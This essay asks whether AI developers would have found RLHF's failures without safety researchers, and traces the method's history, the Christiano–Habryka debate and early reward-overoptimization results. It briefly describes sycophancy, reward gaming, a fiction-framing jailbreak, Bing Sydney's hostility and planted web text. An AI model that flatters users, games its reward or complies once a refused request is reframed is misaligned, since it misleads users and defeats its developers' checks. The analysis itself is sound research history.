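# Would AI developers have found the failures of human-feedback training without safety researchers?

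## What the question asks and what evidence could answer it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes several answers to a request. People say which answer they prefer, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. Researchers who worried about risks from advanced AI did much of the work to bring the method to large language models between 2017 and 2022, and it is now a standard part of building a chatbot. The method has well-known failures. A model trained this way can earn high scores for bad writing, flatter its users, or comply with a request it had refused once somebody rewords it.

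A company that only wants a better product has its own reasons to notice these failures. Capability-driven developers, whose training research aims at more useful or profitable systems, might therefore have found them without help from safety-motivated researchers, who work on a method mainly to reduce risks from advanced AI. Replaceability is the usual term for the degree to which others would have done the same work if the original researchers had not. We can't measure it directly because we can't rerun history. Identifying what other evidence could help requires first understanding how the training works and where it fails.

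### How the training works

After its first stage of training, a language model can only continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then went on to produce text about the governor of Florida and scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of the president's two terms, then stopped.

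OpenAI established the classic three-step method of human-feedback training with its InstructGPT model in 2022. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects good example answers and trains the model to imitate them. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same request, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that reads a request and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

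Why go through a reward model at all? Reinforcement learning needs a number to push up, and for most things people want, nobody can write the formula. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what the right formula would be for a household robot. Picking the better of two attempts is much easier. The reward model turns those picks into numbers by minimising this loss on each comparison:

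$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{pref}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rej}})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{\text{pref}}$ the answer the person preferred, $y_{\text{rej}}$ the one they rejected, and $r$ the reward model's score. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, so $\sigma$ of the score difference can serve as the predicted probability that a person picks $y_{\text{pref}}$. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training shifts the scores until the preferred answer scores higher.

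The last step then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually the one from supervised fine-tuning, and $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$ is the average score over requests $x$ and answers $y$ that $\pi$ writes. The other term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over answers that $\pi$ writes, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows large when the new model favours answers that the old one would hardly ever have written. The number $\beta$ sets the price. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made some answer ten times as likely as before. That answer then carries a charge of $0.1 \times \log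 10$, or about 0.23 points of reward, and has to earn it back.

### Three ways it goes wrong

The penalty exists because the reward model is only an estimate of what people want. Overoptimization means raising a measured score so far that the quality it is meant to measure falls. Suppose raters liked thorough answers, and the reward model learned from them to favour length. Late in training, the language model answers a question about Lisbon's time zone with six paragraphs on the history of timekeeping. Its score is still rising, but people who see the answers now prefer the short ones it gave a month earlier.

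Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. For example, a sycophantic model might list the risks when a user asks whether to put their savings into a restaurant. If another user asks the same question but adds that they have already decided and are thrilled, the model might call the plan bold and well judged.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce something it was trained to refuse. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to open a neighbour's locked door, but write the same instructions as dialogue when the user asks for a chapter of a novel in which a locksmith teaches his apprentice.

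These failures have different causes, which affects who would find them. Lambert regards overoptimization as unavoidable in RLHF because a learned score is always a stand-in for the real goal. If he is right, anyone who trains hard enough will produce it. They may still miss it, because the score keeps rising and someone has to check it against another measure. Sycophancy can occur even when the reward model copies its raters perfectly because, as Lambert notes, the raters' comparisons may already give too much weight to answers that sound supportive or confident. Jailbreaks go unnoticed until someone looks for them.

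### Five questions in one

"Would developers have found these failures anyway?" runs together at least five questions:

1. Would a capability-driven developer have found the failure at all?
2. If so, how much later?
3. Would anyone have studied it as deeply, for instance by measuring how it changes with the size of the model?
4. Would the developer have published the finding or kept it inside the company?
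5. Would people have described it as a product defect, to fix before the next release, or as an alignment problem, meaning a sign that training does not reliably give a model the aims its makers intended?

The question can have five different answers for the same failure. For example, a company might spot a problem within weeks, filter out the bad outputs and tell nobody. It would have found the failure without adding to what anyone else knew.

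People most often skip the question of delay, which is how much later product teams would have found a failure without safety researchers. Suppose a safety team publishes in 2022 that a chatbot abandons correct answers when the user objects, and a product team would have found the same thing in 2024. The safety team's contribution is whatever changed because the problem was known two years earlier. If a firm building a medical chatbot read the paper in 2023 and stopped its system from agreeing with patients' wrong guesses about their doses, the contribution was substantial. It was almost nothing if nobody acted on the paper until the product team found the problem itself.

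An argument over RLHF itself shows how much this way of counting helps, because it turned a dispute about whether the effect was real into one about its size. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his own work on the method between 2017 and 2020. A critic in the comments estimated that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano replied that replaceability was a "huge correction term", and that the critic should ask how much investment had moved forward in time, and how far. Both later gave estimates of the delay, though these were guesswork. Christiano thought that holding back the ChatGPT release would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking) by one to four weeks, while the critic said eight to sixteen.

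### What simultaneous discoveries prove

Sociologists have argued for a century about whether individual scientists are replaceable. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and do not depend on any single inventor. Robert K. Merton went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". A multiple is a discovery that people make more than once, independently. Merton himself called the idea "apparently incorrigible", in a passage quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014). If a discovery made only once counts as a multiple that nobody repeated, it is hard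 to think of a historical record that would refute the hypothesis.

Kaufmann and colleagues trace RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. That is decent evidence that anyone in the field could have thought of learning from comparisons. It is much weaker evidence about who would have applied the idea to large language models, and no evidence about who would have noticed what went wrong.

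Merton's own later work is the best guide to the limits of such evidence. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argued that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. With RLHF, the knowledge was mostly public, but it is uncertain whether enough people would have paid attention without safety-motivated researchers, who may have supplied a large share of it. Merton also pointed out that the record of multiple discoveries leaves out people who worked on the same problem and got nowhere, so nobody knows how many people a given problem needs. He warned that if the number falls far enough, a discovery may stop being inevitable, at least for some years.

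Merton also rejected the inference that when two people make the same discovery, one of them is superfluous. He thought it logically valid but sociologically false, because it assumes that a discovery counts as soon as someone makes it. Many findings go unread, and somebody has to make them again. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many discoveries that remained unknown after his death, and later scientists had to rediscover them. Others would likewise have to rediscover a failure that a company found and filed away. Merton also treated an exceptional scientist as equivalent to a considerable number of lesser ones, so the delay without a particular researcher depends on who that researcher was and how many others were at work.

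Modern counts of simultaneous discoveries need careful interpretation. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports that 64 of 80 papers selected from a set of Nobel Prize-winning work were simultaneous discoveries. Only 34 of those were independent; in the other 30 cases, the same authors had published their finding more than once. In *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), Li, Lin and Wu studied 12,564 highly cited papers. They counted papers as versions of one discovery when each had displaced the same earlier work in later citations. This standard is loose. In their check on the most disruptive papers, a paper and the work it displaced shared a field label only 62 per cent of the time, though chance alone would have given 1.5 per cent.

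More usefully, Li and colleagues found that the number of finders per discovery has a long tail, in which a few discoveries have a great many finders. Merton's mathematical model had implied that finders were distributed more or less at random. Li and colleagues still agree with Merton that discoveries are inevitable, and add that funding and institutions shape how and when breakthroughs come. A general rate of multiple discovery therefore can't show whether developers would have found the failures of RLHF without safety researchers. The history of each failure has to be examined separately, because a problem that everyone is working on gets many finders, while a neglected one may get only one or none.

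### The evidence there is, and what spoils it

Some of that history predates the safety work. The best evidence that a failure could be found without safety researchers is a description from years earlier by someone with no interest in advanced AI, provided it was close enough for developers to have recognised the failure in a chatbot. Where two groups reported the same failure within months of each other, the gap between the reports puts a rough limit on how much later it would have been found without the first group.

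Technical reports from developers that publish little safety research offer a different sort of evidence, since they show what a capability-driven team thinks worth writing down. Omissions are hard to interpret, because a firm that reports no sycophancy may have missed it, chosen not to disclose it, or thought it too ordinary to mention. Failures that reached the public are clearer evidence. Once large numbers of users are complaining, the developer knows about the problem regardless of what its staff have read, so the date of those complaints is the latest date at which it could have found out.

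All of this evidence has two problems, one of which is contamination. Later developers had read the earlier papers, so when a laboratory adds a KL penalty in 2024 and warns that models exploit their reward models, it is probably repeating what it learned from the literature. People also carry knowledge between companies. Christiano's critic refused to treat Anthropic's RLHF work as a second case alongside OpenAI's because the two companies had "in substantial parts the same employees". We therefore learn very little when a developer that had the papers found a failure, but quite a lot when one that had every paper still missed it.

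The other difficulty is that many people can't be classed simply as either safety researchers or developers. In the same exchange, Christiano and his critic disagreed about John Schulman, whose team, Christiano believed, had built ChatGPT. Christiano thought Schulman wanted to make useful things and would have done something equally good regardless. The critic thought he had a safety motive and might have stopped had he thought RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial products. These descriptions could both be true. Many of the people who find failures belong to neither group. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* credits researchers in safety, ethics and human-computer interaction with demonstrating the method's problems over several years, and security researchers, journalists and ordinary users also find failures. When someone outside both groups finds a failure first,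 it shows that the failure would have become known without safety researchers, but not that a developer would have looked for it.

### A test for the cases

One testable conjecture is that a developer focused on capabilities finds a failure when it shows up in something the developer measures, harms the developer's interests, and can be distinguished from ordinary error.

Developers mostly see the failures their tests are built to catch. A commenter on Christiano's essay made this point about two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had supervised tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. Text-davinci-003 was only slightly more accurate on standard benchmarks, but the commenter argued that this may reveal little about how profitable each model would be once hostile users had access to it.

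Whether developers investigate a failure depends on how much it costs them. Gibberish in the output means an expensive training run was wasted, and somebody will have to explain why. But developers may mistake flattery for success for quite a while if it keeps customers coming back.

People can easily overlook the need to distinguish a training failure from ordinary error. When a chatbot endorses a user's mistaken date for a battle, the log looks the same whether the model didn't know the date or was deferring to the user. Someone has to ask the question again without the user's opinion to tell which happened, and people rarely do this unless they already suspect the cause.

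If this conjecture is right, developers should catch crude overoptimization quickly on their own, be slow to catch sycophancy while they measure success by user approval, and take jailbreaks seriously once outsiders start publishing them. Two findings would count against it: that a developer with no safety programme had reported a failure that did it no harm and did not show up in any of its measurements, or that such developers had repeatedly missed a failure that met all the conditions.

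## Preference training: who built it and who else might have

The first case is preference training itself, because researchers could only find its failures once someone was using it. If safety-motivated researchers brought it to language models a year earlier than others would have, the study of its failures could also have started a year earlier. The insider account of how they did it comes mostly from Paul Christiano, who was defending his own choices when he gave it.

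### From Atari games to InstructGPT

In 2015, Christiano first wrote about having people evaluate an AI system's actions and training it towards the ones they rate highly. He explains in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that he thought this was the simplest plausible way to align an AI system. He also expected simple versions to run into trouble, because some consequences are hard to judge and a capable system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He wanted people to work on these problems. But before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, and they had no interest in what would go wrong if it worked. He built the basic method partly to overcome that objection.

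He joined OpenAI full time in 2017 and considered starting with synthetic feedback, with a program standing in for the person. His manager Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing. He and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind then wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. Their picks trained a reward model, and one simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of them. That answered the complaint about cost, at least for robots and games.

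Applying the method to language took longer. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who later led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model, helped Christiano build a prototype using LSTMs, an older type of neural network for text. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had aimed to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and later judged that schedule about 2.5 times too optimistic.

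The failed prototype shows that in 2017 the project needed better language models as well as the idea, and those models came from people with other motives. Google researchers working on ordinary language processing introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, and Radford developed generative pre-training, in which a model learns by predicting text. When a commenter on Christiano's essay claimed that GPT had begun as an alignment strategy, Christiano replied that it had no relationship to alignment. The commenter looked into it and agreed.

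Geoffrey Irving also joined OpenAI in mid-2017. He wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, and he was more convinced than Christiano that they should do this with language models. In 2018 he started a larger team, which had to build much of its own infrastructure because OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time. Its first paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), trained versions of GPT-2 to continue passages in a chosen style and to summarise articles. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* lists it as the first RLHF on language models. The summaries were unimpressive because the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, but the full RLHF procedure now ran on text.

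Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, and people preferred its summaries to the posters' own. Much of the effort went into the raters. The team trained them, gave them feedback on their judgements, found easier ways to frame the question and worked out how to combine the answers. Christiano says the result seemed ready for production, and some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe eventually led that effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike took over the original team.

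InstructGPT gave developers a commercial reason to use RLHF, even if they had no interest in alignment. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion, and a smaller model is much cheaper to run. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post from soon afterwards, recommended the work to "purely capabilities focused folks" because of this result. From early 2022, any developer who read the literature had a published reason to try RLHF, so evidence about who would otherwise have invented it becomes much harder to find.

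### The people who were already training on ratings

Researchers were training programs on human judgements before OpenAI existed. In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, in which a person watches a program act and scores what it does. The program learns to predict the scores and picks the actions with the highest predicted scores. Preference-based reinforcement learning followed in 2011 and used comparisons instead of scores. Neither line of work dealt with general language models, because none worth training existed yet.

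The researchers closest to applying preference training to text worked on machine translation, where the commercial motive is obvious. A website that translates for its users can ask them to rate the result, and a rating costs far less than a professional translation. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) published *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* within weeks of the Atari paper, and their abstract already contained the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback". "Bandit" here means that the system produces one translation, gets one score for it, and is never given the correct translation.

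Nguyen and colleagues simulated human ratings instead of collecting them. They started with a translation system that had learned from ordinary reference translations, and scored its new translations with BLEU, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference. They then distorted the scores to look more like what users would give. They made the scores coarse, as if users could choose among only a few grades, added noise to imitate disagreement between users about the same sentence, and shifted the scores to imitate harsh or lenient raters. The system still improved, using an algorithm in which a second network learns to predict the score, which stabilizes training. This was good evidence that reinforcement learning could cope with messy ratings of text, though it left open whether real ratings would be messy in the same way.

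In *Can Neural Machine Translation Be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues used eBay records in which shoppers had rated translated product titles from one to five stars. The ratings were too unreliable to produce a significant improvement. Training on indirect evidence from shoppers who searched in one language for goods listed in another improved both the search task and the standard measures of translation quality.

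The eBay experiment is probably the most revealing of the period, because it shows a company with money at stake trying feedback training with no apparent safety motive. A product manager who read the results could reasonably have concluded that asking users for ratings was a waste of time and that watching their behaviour was better. OpenAI's summarisation team also faced unreliable judgements, but put a great deal of effort into improving them. Their interest in human evaluation as a long-term strategy gave them a reason to persist that eBay did not have.

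Others might have persisted too. In another 2018 paper, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler collected ratings for 800 translations under controlled conditions. They trained a model to predict the ratings, used its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning, and gained more than one BLEU point. Today this would be called RLHF on text, and it came a year before OpenAI's first paper applying the method to language. In September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's paper, Böhm and colleagues published *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. They had learned a reward function from human ratings of 2,500 summaries and used it to train a summariser, whose output people rated above that of the existing systems in the comparison. Natasha Jaques and colleagues were training dialogue models on people's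 reactions that same year.

Several groups developed similar methods at about the same time, which is decent evidence that someone would have done RLHF on text by 2019 without OpenAI's safety researchers. The evidence is imperfect because anyone writing in 2018 or 2019 could have read the Atari paper, and Nguyen's group, which has the strongest claim to independence, used only simulated ratings.

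These groups lacked a general model and the resources to go with it. Each of them was improving a system for a single task, so the most they could achieve was a better translator or summariser. OpenAI had GPT-2 and then GPT-3, which could attempt almost any written task, so success at summarising suggested that the same procedure might make a model follow instructions in general. OpenAI also collected far more data. Its 2019 summarisation model learned from 60,000 comparisons, while the study by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler used 800 rated translations. An academic group could not easily have collected that much data, but Google or Facebook could have, and it is harder to explain why they hadn't.

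### The argument between Christiano and Habryka

Oliver Habryka, the critic who estimated that ChatGPT led to $10 billion of extra investment, runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place. His January 2023 disagreement with Christiano is the fullest argument anyone has had about whether RLHF was replaceable.

Christiano argues in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that people would eventually have done RLHF anyway, that his team did it before it was commercially important, and that others would have done it when it mattered. He had talked to people at OpenAI before he began, and thought it was never remotely plausible that nobody would think of using reinforcement learning on language models. In a footnote added much later, he made a "wild" guess that his work from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people speeding up AI, though not the top ten, and brought powerful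 AI closer by perhaps a few days.

Habryka replied that by the time ChatGPT came out, no other capabilities-focused laboratory except Anthropic had set up its own RLHF pipeline. If the method was both obvious and valuable, he argued, somebody at Google or Facebook should have done it in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was actually almost two and a half years, which makes his argument stronger.

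DeepMind's Sparrow is the one awkward exception. DeepMind published it in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, and *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) names it alongside ChatGPT and Claude as a prominent RLHF system. Habryka had said that RLHF teams at organisations "not directly downstream" of Christiano's involvement would change his mind. Sparrow doesn't meet that condition, because one of its senior authors, Geoffrey Irving, had started the language-model team at OpenAI. It therefore doesn't refute Habryka's claim, as long as the claim includes that condition.

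Christiano and Habryka drew opposite conclusions from how little other laboratories had worked on RLHF. Habryka recalled from their earlier conversations, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano thought RLHF probably didn't remove an obstacle to selling AI products, because more capability researchers would have been working on it if it did. Habryka thought ChatGPT had shown that the obstacle had been there all along and the companies had missed it. If Christiano was right, the delay without safety researchers would have been short, because companies would have started work as soon as RLHF became profitable. If Habryka was right, companies can overlook a profitable method for years, and the delay could have been long.

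Choosing between them depends on how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Christiano thought most of it came from other factors. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to reach, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3. He expected that supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Habryka called this the likely crux. He thought good example dialogues would have been much more painful to produce and would have given less control over the result, especially over whether the chatbot said something scandalous, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano disagreed on both counts. He said that examples give a developer finer control and that "it's just that supervised fine-tuning is worse". He thought earlier chatbots had failed because their underlying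 models were far weaker.

OpenAI had, almost by accident, run something like the right experiment, since text-davinci-002 had no RLHF and text-davinci-003 did. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested "real but modest" differences. One commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for about a year saw a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less clear one after that. Another had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, with unimpressive results, and thought ChatGPT was plainly better at dialogue on the day it came out. These are impressions from a comment thread, and other things had changed too. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came from a different base model than the original GPT-3, and one commenter pointed to an experiment suggesting that ChatGPT could also take in more of a conversation at once.

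Further down the thread, it came up that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, which matters more for replaceability than any of these impressions. That is also preference training, and one commenter argued that it counts as a form of reinforcement learning, though others found this confusing. So we can learn something from the comparison about the value of the reward model and the reinforcement learning, but nothing about what a chatbot would be like if its developer had never used human ratings. If Christiano is right that the difference was modest, a developer who collected good outputs and trained on them would have got most of the benefit. That developer would still have been using people's approval as its target, with many of the same problems to discover.

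In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought it "reasonably likely" that if Christiano had not led the 2020 summarisation work, no human-feedback paper of similar scale and quality would have appeared for another year or so. She made this estimate before ChatGPT's release, when people had no reason yet to be defensive. She knew the field well, but she had discussed the subject at length with Christiano, so her estimate is not independent of his view. It also applies only to papers of that scale and quality, since smaller ones already existed, as the translation work shows.

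The estimates of a year and a few days can both be right, because a paper could come out a year early and hardly affect the pace of AI if nothing important depended on it during that year. Habryka's objection is that something important did. When he and Christiano worked through the money, they were closer than they had seemed. Habryka estimated total AI investment at $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion came to an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano said he was probably happy to accept. Christiano calculated that this would speed up progress by one or two weeks, or by less than one week if the increase lasted a single year. Habryka thought the money would go much more directly towards artificial general intelligence than most AI spending, so he multiplied its effect by three to five. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and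 Microsoft. Neither of them had data for these steps, and Habryka attributed about half or more of ChatGPT's impact, not all of it, to RLHF.

### What Bing's chatbot adds

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot inside its Bing search engine. Users soon learned its internal code name, Sydney, and found that in long conversations it could become hostile or declare its love for them. Habryka returned to the thread with what he saw as new evidence. Gwern Branwen, a widely read independent writer on AI, had guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, using the next best technique. Habryka said that if this was true, using OpenAI's RLHF instead of ordinary supervised training made the difference between a product that could make money and one that was "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix Sydney with RLHF.

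Other commenters thought Microsoft had simply done a bad job. One pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, unlike text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, a Google dialogue model from early 2022, neither of which had RLHF. Supervised training can evidently produce a better-behaved model than Sydney. Habryka agreed that poor data might be the explanation but remained sceptical, and he offered to bet that if Microsoft relied on more supervised training alone, its chatbot would still fail far more catastrophically than ChatGPT. The comparison with ChatGPT was also flawed because Sydney, unlike ChatGPT at the time, could read web pages, and users were deliberately planting text for it to find.

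Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4, but it does not appear to have published an account of how the model was fine-tuned, so the central claim still rests on Branwen's guess. Even if he guessed correctly, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in its base model, its access to the web and probably the care that went into its training data, so we can't judge from it how good a well-made chatbot without RLHF would have been.

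One commenter suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. The commenter called this a "pretty uninformed" guess, but it would reconcile the unimpressive comparisons between OpenAI's two models with what happened at Bing. If it is right, it also affects how long RLHF would have taken to appear without safety researchers. A company comparing average scores might see no reason to use RLHF until it had released a chatbot to the public and the chatbot's terrible answers had made headlines.

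RLHF might not have been its first response, though. Microsoft initially dealt with Sydney by limiting conversations to five turns, because the strange behaviour mostly appeared in long ones. Christiano had argued that most problems RLHF can solve "can be addressed in other hackier ways as well", and the limit is a good example, though it made the chatbot a worse product. Without RLHF in the literature, developers would probably have kept adding fixes like this for some time before anyone replaced them with something more general.

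### When other developers took it up

Google and Meta were both collecting human ratings of their chatbots' replies before ChatGPT. Google used them without reinforcement learning. For LaMDA, which it described in January 2022, it paid people to judge replies for qualities such as sense, interest and safety, then trained the model to predict those judgements. The system wrote several candidate replies, discarded those with low predicted safety and ranked the rest. The predicted ratings served the same purpose as a reward model, and the method looks very much like the "hackier" alternative Christiano had in mind. Meta invited the public to rate replies from BlenderBot 3, released in August 2022, so that it could use the ratings to improve later versions.

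RLHF spread quickly after ChatGPT. Baidu named it among the techniques behind Ernie Bot in March 2023. In July, Meta described at length how it had trained Llama 2 with RLHF, using more than a million human comparisons. Google described its use of RLHF for Gemini at length in December, though it may well have used the technique earlier in its Bard chatbot. Meta published Llama 2, with a full RLHF pipeline, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that a large company faced no great technical barrier once it had decided to use RLHF.

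Every one of these companies had OpenAI's papers to work from, so the dates are poor evidence of whether any of them would have invented preference training on its own. The Llama 2 report says that many on the team at first preferred supervised training, because example answers give a model more to learn from. It adds that reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability and seemed rather obscure to language researchers. They changed their minds when reinforcement learning proved highly effective, particularly given its cost and the time it took. This was a capable team at a rich company, and it began with doubts even though InstructGPT had been public for some time. A team without InstructGPT would presumably have had stronger doubts and taken longer to overcome them.

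The evidence favours Christiano's view on whether RLHF would have happened and lends considerable support to Habryka's on when. Academic groups had done it on a small scale by 2018 and 2019, and by early 2022 Google had a learned ranking system and needed only one more step to use its scores as a reward. But eBay's star ratings had failed, Meta's researchers tended to favour imitation, and for more than two years after GPT-3 no large developer outside the circle of former OpenAI staff published a comparable system. A delay of one to two years for RLHF on a general language model seems a reasonable guess. The delay could have been shorter if a public embarrassment like Sydney had come early, or much longer if training on highly rated outputs had worked so well that nobody saw a need for anything else. Christiano considered this last possibility the most likely way for RLHF not to catch on.

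### Credit and blame

One commenter argued to Christiano that if other people would have done RLHF anyway, his work on it made no difference, good or bad. If they wouldn't have, he would be responsible for making AI more capable and more profitable, which the commenter thought did more harm than good. On this view, a safety researcher can't claim credit for what the world learned from RLHF and also avoid blame for ChatGPT by saying others would have done RLHF anyway.

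Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". By the same reasoning, he said, scaling up language models would have had no effect on progress towards artificial general intelligence, because somebody would eventually have scaled them up for other purposes. In most of science and engineering, he thought, the main effect of anything is to make things happen sooner. As for the other half of the dilemma, a harmful effect doesn't by itself settle whether the work was worth doing, because it has to be weighed against the benefits.

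Christiano is right about the logic, since the dilemma works only if a contribution is either irreplaceable or worthless, and hardly any are. But his answer leaves open a fair question about consistency that Habryka had raised from the start. Habryka complained that defenders of RLHF work had told him both that it probably wouldn't happen without them and that it wouldn't do much for commercial AI. Christiano denied ever having thought that RLHF would never happen, but his case still requires that the early start helped safety research a lot and the AI industry very little.

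That combination is possible if RLHF was ready before the industry needed it. If OpenAI could not have built an appealing chatbot until its better base models arrived in 2022, the method would still have been ready in time had the summarisation paper appeared in 2021 instead of 2020. ChatGPT would have come out on much the same date, and safety researchers would have lost a year of studying how the method fails. If instead OpenAI needed every month between the paper and the product to get RLHF working, delaying the paper by a year could have delayed ChatGPT by about a year, unless supervised training had filled the gap. Christiano also argued that even this delay would have mattered less than it seems. He thought that holding the method back would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly when they found out, which would make up much of the lost time.

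The benefits are also open to doubt, and Christiano himself gave what he called the most compelling argument against his work having had much impact. The main reason for doing RLHF early was to move on to harder methods, such as debate and breaking a task into parts that people can check. He had expected these to start working in interesting ways on a fairly small version of GPT-3, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work went badly on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suited smaller models.

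The argument applies to techniques that needed stronger models, and much less to the study of RLHF's own failures, which needed only a reward model and someone willing to train too hard against it. He also thought it good to steer people towards a method that was cleaner and more flexible than a collection of hacks "with no knob to change the reward function". With a separate reward model, a researcher can train increasingly hard against the same score and ask people at each stage whether the answers are still improving. Stiennon and colleagues did this in their 2020 paper, more than two years before ChatGPT.

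## Overoptimization: scores that rise while quality falls

By 2017, researchers at Google and Salesforce had pushed language systems towards higher scores and found that people disliked the results. This was before Stiennon's team found the same problem, and before anyone had applied RLHF to a large language model. The earlier researchers trained against fixed formulas instead of reward models, so the question is how much of the later discovery they had already made.

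### Translation and summarisation

Most of this work used BLEU, the word-overlap score that Nguyen's group used to simulate human ratings, or ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries. Both take almost no compute, which makes them tempting as rewards.

Google tried this on the neural network that was replacing its older translation system. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) first trained the network to imitate human translations, which took about six days on 96 graphics processors for English to French, and then spent about three more days on reinforcement learning. BLEU works badly on single sentences, so they used a similar score as the reward. They counted the runs of one to four words that the machine's sentence and the human one had in common, then divided by the total number of such runs in the longer sentence.

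Google's best English–French system combined eight networks, and reinforcement learning raised its BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16. Google asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The average rating was 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after. The same raters gave human translations 4.82 and an older phrase-based system 3.87, so they could evidently tell good translations from bad ones.

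Wu and colleagues offered three possible explanations. Five hundred examples might have been too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU points might have been too small for people to notice, or BLEU might not have matched what people mean by a good translation. They never found out which was right, and didn't need to. The result made them doubt that reinforcement learning was improving anything except the metric, so they left it out of their experiments on Google's production data.

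At Google the ratings stayed level while the score rose, a mild form of the problem, but at Salesforce the ratings fell. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) compared three ways of training a program to summarise news articles. One version was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Another was given further training by reinforcement learning, with ROUGE-L as the reward, and a third was trained on a mixture of the two objectives. Five people rated each version's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

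| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

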